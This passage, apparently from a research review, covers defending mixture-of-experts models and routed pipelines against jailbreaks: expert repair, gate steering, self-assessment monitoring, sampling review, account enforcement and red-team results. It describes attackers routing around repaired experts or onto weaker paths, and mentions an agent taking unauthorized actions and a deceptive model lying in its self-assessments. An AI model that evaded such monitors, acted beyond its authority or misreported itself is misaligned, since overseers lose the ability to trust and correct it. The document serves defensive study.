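$$g_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{T}} e^{z_j}}.$$

Some models compute weights over all experts and don't rescale them after selection, so the selected experts' weights sum to less than 1.

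In this invented example, a layer has four experts and $k = 2$. A slight change to the prompt raises expert C's score from 1.0 to 1.2.

| Expert | Score before | Weight before | Score after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.71 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| B | 1.1 | 0.29 | 1.1 | 0 |
| C | 1.0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.31 |
| D | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Expert B's score hasn't changed, but B no longer contributes anything for this token. If B helped the model refuse, this layer loses that help. One such swap rarely matters, because the model makes thousands of selections per prompt. *MASCing* (te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that some models also run shared experts on every token, whatever the gate's scores.

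Training rewards the gate for good predictions and for spreading work evenly across experts, so it can reward a selection whether or not that selection leads to a refusal. Siddiky notes that Mixtral's developers found that its routing followed syntax more than subject matter.

A developer can deliberately train a gate for safety. *UpSafe°C* (2025) copies parts of an ordinary model, trains some of the copies as safety experts, and trains the gate to activate them on harmful prompts, as a "soft guardrail". Such a gate is a harm classifier built into the model, so a harmful request that looks harmless could presumably fool it, just as it could fool a separate classifier.

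### The search for safety-related experts

Most searches for safety-critical experts start by counting how often the gate selects each expert. *SAFEx* (2025), an early example, concluded that the safety of several well-known models relies heavily on a small subset of experts.

Liang and colleagues, who proposed routing-aware safety alignment (RASA) in February 2026, count selections over pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair ask for the same harmful thing, but the model refuses one and answers the other, which uses a jailbreak. The score for expert $e$ in layer $l$ is

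$$\Delta_{l,e} = P(\text{active} \mid \text{answered}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{refused}).$$

An expert that is active on 30% of the answered prompts and 12% of the refused ones scores 0.18. Liang and colleagues call high-scoring experts "safety-critical". *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the same term for nearly the opposite, experts that harmful requests normally activate and that help the model refuse. Clearer names would be "jailbreak-linked" for the first group and "refusal-supporting" for the second.

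A high score doesn't prove that an expert causes harmful answers. A jailbreak changes a prompt's length, vocabulary and format, so an expert that specializes in odd formatting could score highly without affecting refusals. Experts can also score highly by chance. OLMoE, a small open model common in this research, has 1,024 experts across its 16 layers, so if only 1% of them did so, the search would produce about ten false positives. Siddiky compared ten harmful prompts with ten benign ones across Mixtral's 256 experts, so some of the differences he found are probably noise.

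Researchers learn more by changing an expert and observing the output than by counting activations, which shows only when the expert was active. In a harmless example from *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a model had to continue a sentence about a patient's diagnosis. Disabling one expert in one layer cut the probability of the word "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%.

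Siddiky's experiments on Mixtral lacked a stable baseline, however, which makes the effect of disabling experts hard to judge. Disabling five experts that had been more active on benign prompts reduced the number of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts from 24 to 14. Disabling five chosen by a different measure reduced it from 34 to 22. The unmodified model's counts, 24 and 34, differed by about as much as disabling the experts changed them.

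Studies that compare selection counts with causal measures disagree about how useful the counts are. Liang and colleagues checked their selection of experts in OLMoE against a slower method that traces each expert's influence on the output. Both methods picked 58% to 66% of the experts that either one picked, compared with about 7% by chance. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) found that selection frequency was a poor guide to which experts carry the refusal signal in two of its three models, and that part of the signal lies outside the experts.

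### Routing-aware safety alignment

RASA tries to make jailbreak-linked experts safe instead of steering requests away from them. It alternates between two kinds of training, for three rounds.

First, it freezes the gates and trains only the highest-scoring experts, about 10% to 15% of each layer, to refuse jailbreak prompts. Another language model writes the example refusals in varied wording so that the experts don't just memorize one phrase. At the start of each round, Liang and colleagues check the prompt pairs and keep only those in which the model still refuses one prompt and answers the other.

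RASA then freezes the experts and trains the gates. For each of the model's $L$ layers, let $\bar{p}_{\text{ref}}$ be the average distribution of routing probabilities over experts for the refused prompts, and let $\bar{p}_{\text{adv}}$ be the same average for the jailbreak prompts. The consistency loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{router}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\bar{p}^{(l)}_{\text{ref}} \,\Big\|\, \bar{p}^{(l)}_{\text{adv}}\right), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

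The loss is zero when the two distributions match. If the router divides its probability evenly between two experts for refused prompts and 80 to 20 for jailbreak prompts, the layer's loss is 0.22. RASA needs this step because, as Liang and colleagues report, the wording of a prompt can shift routing enough to weaken refusals. The step also keeps harmless requests from drifting towards experts that were just trained to refuse. In one OLMoE test, skipping it raised false refusals by 12 percentage points.

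#### Results

Liang and colleagues tested RASA on OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B. For OLMoE and Qwen3, they compared it with two earlier defences. SteerMoE lowers the gate's scores for suspect experts while the model runs, and SafeMoE, by Kim and colleagues, keeps routing close to that of a safe reference model during training. The table gives the share of responses that were harmless when three published jailbreak methods were applied to 100 requests held out of training. The last column gives the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests that the model refused.

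| Model and defence | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, original | 47% | 10% | 24% | 17% |
| OLMoE, SteerMoE | 50% | 13% | 27% | 17% |
| OLMoE, SafeMoE | 53% | 18% | 30% | 22% |
| OLMoE, RASA | 100% | 100% | 98% | 24% |
| Qwen3, original | 4% | 4% | 9% | 5% |
| Qwen3, SteerMoE | 7% | 8% | 11% | 6% |
| Qwen3, SafeMoE | 12% | 8% | 13% | 23% |
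| Qwen3, RASA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 24% |

On Mixtral, RASA reached at least 97%. Even with a perfect score on 100 requests, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejudged those from OLMoE, the rates were 93% to 96%. The comparison puts SafeMoE at a disadvantage because Kim and colleagues designed it to protect a model during later training, not to stop jailbreaks.

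RASA's largest side effect was on Qwen3, which refused 24% of harmless but sensitive requests after RASA, up from 5%. Retraining all of Qwen3's parameters instead raised that rate to between 50% and 97%. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same or rose slightly after RASA.

The table shows RASA at its best, because its training included all three jailbreak methods. After training on the first method alone, OLMoE responded harmlessly to only 18% and 20% of requests that used the other two. Multi-turn conversations were also harder. On recorded jailbreaks of this kind, RASA raised the rate of harmless responses from 18% to 68% for OLMoE and from 6% to 76% for Qwen3. Against automated attackers that adapted to OLMoE's replies, the rate was 20% with RASA and 45% to 55% with a version designed for conversations.

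Liang and colleagues also tested an attacker who had full access to OLMoE's weights, knew about RASA and tried to steer requests around the repaired experts. In the only such attack they tried, the attacker succeeded 85% of the time against the original model, 60% after ordinary retraining and 12% after RASA.

#### Did RASA repair the right experts?

The most important experiment compares RASA with ordinary safety training, which updates every parameter. Liang and colleagues recorded how the original OLMoE routed each jailbreak prompt, then forced the retrained models to use the same routing while processing that prompt. This reduced the share of harmless responses from 99–100% to 54–61% in models given ordinary training, but only from 100% to 94–96% in models trained with RASA.

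Restoring the original routing thus erased between 51% and 73% of the gains from ordinary training, depending on the jailbreak method. Liang and colleagues are probably right that this training mostly routed around unsafe experts, but the test favours RASA. RASA's experts learned to refuse while the gates were frozen close to their original settings, so they had trained under nearly the same routing that the test restored. In ordinary training, the experts and gates changed together, and some of the loss may come from using those experts in combinations they hadn't trained in.

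In another test, resetting the repaired experts to their original parameters cut harmless responses from 100% to 31%, while resetting the same number of randomly chosen experts left the rate at 92%. This comparison is limited evidence because RASA never changes most experts, so resetting a random one usually does nothing. In a more informative test, moving the repaired experts into the original model, with its original gates, raised harmless responses from 10% to 74%, so the repaired experts could supply most of the improvement by themselves.

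A developer can apparently teach a model to refuse by training almost any of its experts, but choosing them by score helps the model avoid refusing harmless requests. When Liang and colleagues trained randomly chosen OLMoE experts on the first jailbreak method, the model resisted that method just as well. It also responded harmlessly to 96% and 84% of requests that used the other two methods, far more than after RASA. But it refused 34% of harmless sensitive requests, compared with 12% after the same training on selected experts.

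### Does the gate respond to harmful intent?

In May 2026, a different experiment cast doubt on the idea that safety depends on sending harmful requests to particular experts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RASET*, wrote pairs of prompts with the same topic and sentence structure but different intent. One pair asks for plans to turn a city into ruins and for plans to build a beautiful one. They then measured how differently the gates treated the two prompts, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the routing distributions $P$ and $Q$:

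$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q).$$

The matched pairs had an average divergence of 0.1006. Two randomly chosen harmful prompts differed by 0.2362, and two randomly chosen benign ones by 0.2282. Changing the intent therefore moved the routing less than half as far as changing the subject did.

Zhang and colleagues compared how three models processed a refusal and a compliant answer to the same harmful prompt. On average, between 7.2 and 7.9 of the eight experts that each layer used most were the same in both cases. When they switched the topic from programming to translation and kept the refusing style, the overlap was only 2.9. They conclude that the gate selects experts mainly by topic, and that refusal arises inside the experts that would have handled the topic anyway.

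The matched-pair result rests on little data. Zhang and colleagues list seven pairs, all handmade, and one arguably differs in topic as well as intent, since it contrasts ruining a city with building one. They also did not compare harmless prompts that differ by only a word or two, so the 0.1006 could reflect vocabulary, intent or both.

Even a small shift in routing can carry information. Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RouteScan*, built a detector that lets an auditor look for harmful requests without reading them. Unlike an activation probe, it uses only how much work each expert did while the model processed the prompt, which it estimates from activity on the graphics processor. The workload of expert $i$ in one layer is the number of the prompt's $T$ tokens that the gate sent to it:

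$$\ell_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{I}\big[\,i \in \mathcal{T}_t\,\big],$$

where $\mathcal{T}_t$ is the set of experts selected for token $t$, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the expert is in that set and 0 otherwise. Lv and colleagues tested the detector on harmful prompts and on benign versions with the same phrasing. On benchmarks absent from its training data, it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random benign one more than 91% of the time for all four models.

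This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' result. The divergence measures how far routing moves in total, while a detector can add up small, consistent shifts. If harmful prompts reliably used a few dozen experts slightly more, the detector could be accurate even with a tiny total divergence. However, Lv and colleagues made their benign prompts by replacing the dangerous words, so the detector may have learned to recognize the routing of those words. Neither experiment fully separates a prompt's intent from its wording.

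### The gate, the experts or both?

A layer's output depends on its experts' weights and on what those experts produce. If the weights change by $\Delta g_i$ and the experts' outputs by $\Delta E_i$, the layer's output changes by

$$\Delta y = \sum_i \Delta g_i\,E_i + \sum_i g_i\,\Delta E_i + \sum_i \Delta g_i\,\Delta E_i.$$

The first sum is the effect of mixing the same experts differently. The second is the effect of changes in the experts' outputs when the mixture stays the same, either because training changed the experts or because earlier parts of the model gave them different input. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of refusals and compliant answers suggests that a model can switch between the two with almost no change in the mixing weights. It doesn't show whether a large change in those weights would also weaken refusals, but three other studies bear on that question.

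Kim and colleagues studied models that customers fine-tune on their own data. When that data included some harmful examples, OLMoE's share of unsafe answers rose from 0% to 62%, and its routing of harmful requests drifted from that of the original model. Their defence, SafeMoE, penalises this drift during training. It cut OLMoE's unsafe answers to 5% and added about 2% to training time. On Mixtral-8x22B, which has 141 billion parameters, it cut unsafe answers from 78% to 8%.

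Kim and colleagues take this as confirmation that routing is central to safety. But their penalty adjusts the whole model, not just the gates, so although the defence works, it doesn't isolate the gates' effect. The easiest way to keep a layer's routing unchanged may be to keep the activations entering that layer unchanged, which would also preserve whatever else in the model depends on them.

The evidence from MASCing is cleaner because te Lintelo and colleagues change none of the model's parameters and only add a fixed adjustment to the gates' scores. To find it, they train a small network to predict from those scores whether the model will behave safely, then search for a change to a few experts' scores that makes the network predict safer behaviour. Across seven models, the share of multi-turn jailbreaks that failed rose from 52.5% to 83.9%. Against attackers who knew about the defence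 and adapted to it, the share rose from 30.7% to 74.3%. The share of benign prompts refused rose by at most 4.3%.

MASCing shows that different routing can produce more refusals, but not that the gate was separating harmful requests from harmless ones beforehand. SteerMoE also adjusts the gate's scores while the model is running, and it gained only two to four percentage points in Liang and colleagues' tests, so the gain depends heavily on which scores the operator changes.

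#### Fewer experts, fewer refusals

Operators can also weaken refusals by accident. To save time, some run fewer experts per token than the developers intended. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with about two-thirds of the usual number. Under one published jailbreak, the share of harmful answers rose from 46.6% to 65.0% for Qwen1.5-MoE, by 9.5 percentage points for OLMoE, and by 6.6 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. General knowledge scores fell by less than two points, so an operator who tested only accuracy would probably have missed the problem.

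The other six models showed no significant increase, and two of them became safer. One possible reason is that the three affected models don't rescale the remaining weights, so removing experts also reduces the total contribution of those that are left. None of the four models that rescale the weights showed a significant increase, but neither did two others that don't, so this is at most part of the explanation.

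Running fewer experts weakens refusals mostly while the model reads the prompt and writes its first few words. Those words probably matter so much because an answer that begins as a refusal tends to continue as one. Potraghloo and colleagues therefore run all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, then switch to the smaller number. On 889 new requests, running fewer experts throughout raised the rate of harmful answers by 5.8 to 21.4 percentage points in the three affected models, compared with 0.6 to 2.6 points with the delayed switch. In tests with small batches of requests, the delayed switch kept at least 85% of the gain in speed.

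#### Where in the model?

Two of these studies implicate opposite ends of the same model, OLMoE. Between 86% and 96% of the experts that Liang and colleagues selected for repair were in the first four of its 16 layers. Kim and colleagues found the most drift in the upper layers, and protecting only the top eight worked about as well as protecting all 16. The results may differ because Liang and colleagues studied jailbreaks, while Kim and colleagues studied training on harmful examples. A jailbreak changes the surface of a prompt, which early layers process, while harmful training may mainly change how later layers handle the prompt's meaning. The concentration in early layers also depends on the selection method, since it disappeared when Liang and colleagues averaged each expert's score over all batches before choosing.

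The gate seems to select experts mainly by subject or wording rather than route harmful requests to a dedicated group of refusal experts. Refusal probably depends mostly on the experts and the activations that reach them. But in several models, it also depends on using roughly the combination of experts that was active during safety training, so a large enough change in routing can disrupt it. Marbut and colleagues found that part of the refusal signal lies outside the experts, which may help explain why refusals often partly survive such changes.

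### Lessons for pipelines of separate components

Liang and colleagues' result on ordinary safety training has a close parallel in services that use a model router. In the RerouteGuard experiments, the two models gave harmful answers to 76% and 10.4% of harmful prompts. If a router sent half of these prompts to each model, the overall rate would be about 43%. If the operator then retrained the router on known attacks until only 5% went to the weaker model, the rate would fall to about 14%, although neither model would have become safer. An attacker who learned to steer prompts to the weaker model would still get harmful answers 76% of the time. Any operator can run the equivalent of restoring the original routing by sending the whole test set to each model directly.

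The SafeStart result also applies here. An operator who changes a router's threshold or replaces its cheap model to save money should remeasure refusals as well as accuracy.

In an escalation design, the second check never runs on inputs the first stage misses, so the first stage's recall caps the recall of the whole pipeline. Mixture-of-experts models have no direct counterpart to this cap. A poor choice of experts affects one token in one layer, and the remaining layers may compensate for it. A single expert also can't refuse a request by itself, because it produces only part of an intermediate result.

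An unsafe expert inside a model is harder to fix than an unsafe model in a router's pool. An operator can drop a model from the pool without affecting the others. Removing an expert also removes its contribution to ordinary answers, and Siddiky found that most of Mixtral's experts handle harmful and benign prompts alike. The developer has to retrain the expert or adjust the gate, and then check that the model hasn't become worse at something else.

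Someone using a hosted mixture-of-experts model can influence the gate only through the text of a request and normally can't see which experts it selects, whereas users of a model router or a fallback system can often tell which model answered. Anyone who downloads an open model's weights can alter the gates and experts directly. Defences such as MASCing work only while the operator controls the model, because someone running their own copy can leave the adjustment out.

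## What limits the damage when routing fails?

Any routing step will sometimes send a harmful request down the wrong path, because of an attack or an ordinary mistake. How much harm follows depends on which safeguards still apply on that path and how soon the operator notices. Operators can improve those safeguards and detect failures sooner without making routing more accurate.

No path should rely on the routing step alone. In an early plan for protecting its more capable models, Anthropic described four layers of safeguards, each designed to catch misuse that earlier ones might let through. A layer can do that only if it receives the requests that the earlier layers missed. The second stage of a cascade receives only what the first stage flags, so it can't catch what the first stage misses. The model's own refusals still apply to those requests, as does any check that runs on all traffic.

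### A minimum standard on every path

Suppose a pipeline has $m$ paths, and each gives a harmful answer to at most a share $h$ of harmful requests. If an attacker can choose the path for every request, the share $A$ that gets a harmful answer on at least one path satisfies

$$A \le m h.$$

If a pipeline has three paths that each fail on 1% of requests, an attacker with complete control of the router would get harmful answers to at most 3%. This assumes that a path always treats the same request the same way. If it doesn't, repeated attempts can raise the figure. If one of the three paths fails on 76% of requests, as Mixtral did in the RerouteGuard experiments, the attacker can get harmful answers to at least 76% by sending every request to that path. An operator should therefore judge a pipeline by its worst path, and drop or retrain any model that falls below the standard.

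OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 give an idea of how safely models respond without a monitor. Biologists with experience of attacking models wrote prompts to extract weapons information or practical dual-use help. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking responded acceptably to 92.1% of these prompts, and that the smaller version, which took over when users reached their limits, did so for 93.6%. On this test, at least, being switched to the smaller model gave an attacker no advantage. Other safeguards had to catch the remaining 6% to 8%.

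The standard also has to cover paths that the public never uses. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on a path used by contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic later scanned everything the contractors had written and flagged 1,197 transcripts. Contractors are probably less likely than anonymous users to want a weapon, so the lapse may have done little harm. But tests of the public product would never have found it. An operator needs a list of every path to the model and a way to confirm that the checks on each one are running.

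### When the router is uncertain or unavailable

A router should send uncertain cases to the more closely guarded path. Google's probe for Gemini does this by sending requests with intermediate scores to a language model. An operator can also escalate requests when two classifiers disagree. Neither rule helps if every classifier gives a disguised request a confident but wrong score, so some triggers for escalation, such as an unfamiliar language or format, should not depend on the scores.

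Classifiers can also fail to return a result, for example because of a software fault. OpenAI lists "system reliability" above 99.9% for both tiers of its GPT-5 monitor. If that is the share of requests for which a tier returns a result, a service with ten million requests a day could have up to 10,000 without one. Letting these requests through could give an attacker a way past the pipeline without fooling any classifier, but refusing them blocks users whenever a classifier returns no result.

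In an escalation design, the operator can send the unclassified requests to the second stage instead. If a second-stage check uses three units of compute, doing this for 0.1% of traffic adds only 0.003 units to the average request. A complete failure of the first stage is harder to handle. A second stage built for a tenth of traffic would receive ten times its normal load, so the operator might have to switch off the most dangerous capabilities until the first stage recovers. Failures are easier to handle in a model router, which can default to whichever model refuses harmful requests most reliably.

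### Self-assessment

Running an accurate check on everything would avoid the recall cap, but a separate model capable enough to do it is expensive. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a cheaper method called self-assessment. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then records whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. The user doesn't see the instruction or the assessment, and neither becomes part of the later conversation.

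Self-assessment needs less computation than a separate classifier because it reuses work the model has already done. While writing a response, a language model stores intermediate results for all the earlier text in the KV cache. A separate classifier has to process the conversation from the beginning. If the conversation is 20,000 tokens long, the classifier must read all 20,000, while self-assessment might need a hundred or so new tokens. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), reports that the extra computation is less than 2% on real traffic.

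Anthropic compared self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 with a stronger classifier. With false positives held to 1%, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier flagged and 94% of those it ranked as high priority. These figures aren't true recall, because the stronger classifier also misses some harmful conversations. Suppose it finds 80% of them and never flags a harmless one. Self-assessment's true recall would then be at least $0.8 \times 0.78 = 62\%$, and as high as 82% if it caught every harmful conversation that the stronger classifier missed.

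Anthropic trained the skill in two steps, according to 凤凰网. Claude first learned from example assessments by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then practised in simulated conversations that rewarded correct labels. To test whether Claude was only memorizing kinds of misuse, the researchers left out all training examples of either cyberattacks or fraud. Recall on the missing category hardly fell. This is encouraging for a check meant to catch what a router missed, because the router's designers are likely to have overlooked new disguises and new kinds of misuse.

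#### What it found

The strongest evidence for self-assessment comes from real traffic. Since June it has exposed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. It flagged more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, and Anthropic sent evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September it led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude's coding tool to automate romance and investment scams. It also recorded cases in which Claude, working as an agent, took actions the user hadn't authorized.

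These cases involved many conversations, which suits Anthropic's nightly process of grouping flags by organization and passing accounts with repeated high-priority flags to the safety team. Grouping makes a 1% false positive rate much more manageable. On ten million harmless conversations a day, that rate produces 100,000 false flags, far too many for people to read. But if a harmless account has 50 conversations a day and the errors are independent, the chance of five or more false flags in a day is only about 1 in 7,000. At 78% recall, an account with 20 harmful conversations would collect about 16 flags.

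The errors won't really be independent, because a virologist whose ordinary work resembles misuse will trigger flags repeatedly. Reviewers then have to determine whether the flags reflect persistent misuse or a persistent misunderstanding of the work. Anthropic can add an instruction to treat certain work as legitimate, such as research on flaws in a named open-source system. Claude then clears work on that system and continues to flag attacks on other systems.

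#### Where it could fail

In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O'Shei (2026) objects that a jailbreak that persuades Claude to answer might also persuade it that the answer was fine. Self-assessment uses the same model and the same conversation, whereas a small separate classifier understands less but is isolated from the argument or persona that persuaded the main model. O'Shei expects operators to keep both checks, which seems right because they are likely to fail on different requests.

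One test gives the objection some support. When Anthropic used self-assessment to block attacks as they happened, it cut their success rate only from 79% to 54%. 凤凰网 attributes this weak result to attackers being able to see each block and keep changing the request until one gets through. If the same assessment runs silently after the answer, the attacker learns nothing from it but already has the answer. Silent assessment is therefore much more useful against fraud, which takes hundreds of conversations, than against someone who needs one dangerous answer.

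The quality of the assessment also depends heavily on the model. In a comparison of four model sizes at a 1% false positive rate, recall ranged from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. This is a problem for services that route between models, because if a router sends a harmful request to a small model that refuses less reliably, that same model also assesses the conversation. An operator could have the large model assess those conversations instead, but it would have to read them from the beginning, which would eliminate most of the saving.

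Claude learned to assess conversations from another model, so it may have inherited that model's blind spots. A future model that deceives users could presumably also lie in its assessments, so the method is better suited to detecting misuse by people than misbehaviour by the model.

### Random review of unflagged traffic

An operator without a cheap universal check can still run the expensive one on a random sample of what the first stage let through. The arithmetic is favourable. Take a cascade like the one Cunningham and colleagues built, in which the first stage costs 1 unit per request, the second costs 3, and the first escalates 10% of traffic. The average cost is 1.3 units. Reviewing 2% of the other 90% adds

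$$0.90 \times 0.02 \times 3 = 0.054$$

units, or about 4%.

A request that evades the first stage has only a 2% chance of review, but someone who sends many such requests is likely to have at least one reviewed. The probability that the operator reviews at least one of $n$ evading requests is $1 - 0.98^n$, which is 87% for 100 requests.

Review doesn't guarantee detection, because the second stage also misses some harmful requests. If its recall on these requests is $r$ and its errors are independent, the probability of catching at least one is

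$$1 - (1 - 0.02\,r)^n.$$

| Evading requests sent | Perfect reviewer | Recall of 83.8% | Recall of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 18% | 16% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 82% | 63% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 99% | 95% |

The middle recall comes from OpenAI's reasoning monitor on its hard test set. The independence assumption favors the defender, because an attacker who has found one good disguise will probably reuse it, and a reviewer that misses it once may miss it every time. If the reviewer has a 50% chance of recognizing a given disguise, and either always or never recognizes it, the probability of catching someone who sends 100 requests is $0.5 \times 0.87 = 43\%$ instead of 63%. A reviewer that differs from both stages, such as a person or another company's model, would help more than running the same classifier again.

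False alarms limit what the operator can do with the results. Out of ten million requests a day, this scheme reviews 180,000. Cunningham and colleagues set their second-stage classifier to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations, which here would mean about 180 false alarms a day. If attackers sent 100 evading requests a day, the sample would contain about two of them. People could read all the flagged requests, but refusing service to everyone flagged would block nearly 90 innocent users for each attacker.

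Random review also lets the operator estimate how much the first stage misses, which reviewing only flagged traffic cannot do. Suppose that over a month people confirm 700 harmful requests among the escalated traffic and 6 in the random sample. Since the sample covers 2% of unflagged traffic, those 6 represent about 300 missed requests, and the first stage's recall is about $700/(700+300) = 70\%$. With so few cases the estimate is rough, and the true number missed could plausibly be from 110 to 650, which would put recall between 52% and 86%. Harmful requests that the reviewers also miss would make the true recall lower. The estimate is still based on real traffic, and a drop in it would warn the operator that attackers have found a new way past the first stage.

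An operator who can review 2% of unflagged traffic could review 11% of the highest-scoring tenth and 1% of the rest, instead of sampling uniformly. If someone sends ten requests that score just below the threshold, the chance that at least one is reviewed would rise from 18% to 69%. The operator should still sample the rest, because a very well disguised request gets a low score.

### From requests to accounts

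Finding a way past a classifier usually takes many attempts, and the failed ones leave a record. In a contest to jailbreak gpt-5-thinking, the system blocked participants about once every four messages. If each message has an independent one-in-four chance of being blocked, someone has about a 6% chance of sending ten without a block. OpenAI expects that causing severe biological harm through this kind of probing would take weeks or months. During that time, account-level enforcement can identify and stop the person.

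For GPT-5, OpenAI combined automated scans with review by experts on biological threats, banned users who sought weapons help, and tried to stop them returning with new accounts. In extreme cases it may notify the police. Banning individuals is harder when they use a business customer's application, because one developer's account can carry requests from thousands of people. OpenAI therefore introduced an identifier that lets developers distinguish their users, so that it can block one person without cutting off the whole application. It may also withhold answers from a flagged user until the monitor has checked them.

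A lesser penalty is to lower the threshold for flagging the account's requests. Anthropic temporarily applies more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly break its rules, and removes them after a period with few violations. It has also developed the option to disable a tool for accounts that show signs of misuse, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*. Limiting the stricter setting to a few accounts reduces the number of harmless requests it flags. If a lower threshold raised the false positive rate from 1% to 10%, it would flag 900,000 more of every ten million harmless requests, but only 900 more if it applied just to accounts that send 0.1% of those requests.

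Determined attackers can get around enforcement against an account by using new or stolen ones, and Anthropic has already seen business customers' credentials stolen. It also doesn't stop other people who know the same technique.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps and systems for monitoring dissidents. Only one, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, used a Fable or Mythos-class model. The others used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Fable 5 had been on general release for only about two of those months, though its stricter safeguards may also have pushed attackers elsewhere. Fable's fallback models are also Opus models, so monitoring has to continue after the fallback.

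### Repair and the severity scale

Once an operator knows about a successful technique, the remaining damage depends on how long the repair takes. Suppose people use a technique ten times a day. With 2% random review and a perfect reviewer, the operator would first see it after about five days on average. If a new classifier then takes two weeks, as Anthropic's did in June 2026, the technique works about 190 times, 140 of them after its discovery. In this example, faster repair would prevent more uses than faster detection would.

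For GPT-5, OpenAI set up a protocol for finding, ranking and fixing vulnerabilities after launch. By the release of GPT-6 Astra, it had a 24-hour response team and was retesting every jailbreak from earlier testing periods. Such regression tests keep old vulnerabilities from returning when someone changes a threshold or replaces a model, but they provide little evidence about techniques that nobody has reported. Hurried repairs can add false positives, as Anthropic's did in June.

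With several reports waiting, the team has to decide which to fix first. After restoring Fable 5 in July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale for this purpose. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating starts from four scores:

| Axis | What it measures | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
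| Capability gain | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Answers that substantially speed up an expert's work |
| Breadth | How many tasks or targets it works on | One technique for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | The effort and skill with AI models needed to turn it into a working attack | Almost no effort |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain it | The technique is already public |

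Adding the scores gives a provisional level. Reviewers can raise this level but not lower it, for example if no quick fix exists or if the technique is worse when combined with another. If the capability gain is zero, the rating stays at level 0 regardless of the other scores.

This makes severity depend on what else is available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before it became public in December 2021 would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would rate 0, because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

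The scale distinguishes dangerous routing errors from other routing errors, which was the point in dispute in June. If outsiders accept Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could do the same work, the bypass that Amazon's researchers found would provide no capability gain and rate 0. A common scale would have given the company and the government a shared question, but it might not have settled their dispute, because the capability score depends on which tasks and comparison models the scorer chooses. A developer that scores its own model also has an interest in the result. The rule against lowering a rating is a weak protection, since the developer can give low scores to begin with. OpenAI is also working with industry partners on a common rating system, and a scale that several companies and governments apply would be easier to trust.

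### Testing the whole pipeline

Operators would rather find these failures before attackers do. A useful test reports recall separately for each kind of input on each path, which takes a lot of examples. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least $r$, a test in which the system misses nothing needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln r}$$

harmful requests, which is 59 for a recall of 95% and 299 for 99%. A pipeline with ten kinds of input and four paths has 40 combinations, so the totals are 2,360 and nearly 12,000. An operator who can't afford that could test every combination lightly and then concentrate on the worst, using fresh examples.

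For each request, the test should record whether the first stage escalated it, whether the second stage flagged it, and how the model responds without the classifiers. SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra included a version without the classifiers. Otherwise, it would not have found that the model itself had almost stopped refusing some requests. Outsiders can rarely run such tests. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* says that independent researchers have no access to the monitoring systems of the leading companies, and calls for much more thorough study of such components. Whole-system tests are still necessary, because component scores don't show whether the same request can defeat every component.

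#### The GPT-5 red-team results

OpenAI had several groups with different levels of access test gpt-5-thinking for biological weapons risks. They included its own recruits, contestants on the red-teaming competition platform Gray Swan, the research organization FAR.AI, and the UK AI Security Institute.

| Testers | Effort or access | What got past the model | What got past every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
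| 19 biologists recruited by OpenAI | About 380 hours | 46 reports, 3 with practically useful detail | None of the 3 |
| Gray Swan contestants | 28,367 attempts | 277 high-quality reports | None found in a sample of 60 |
| FAR.AI | 80 hours over one week | Several partial weaknesses | A possible attack that badly degraded the answers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Private details of the monitor | Several jailbreaks with no loss of ability | One jailbreak |

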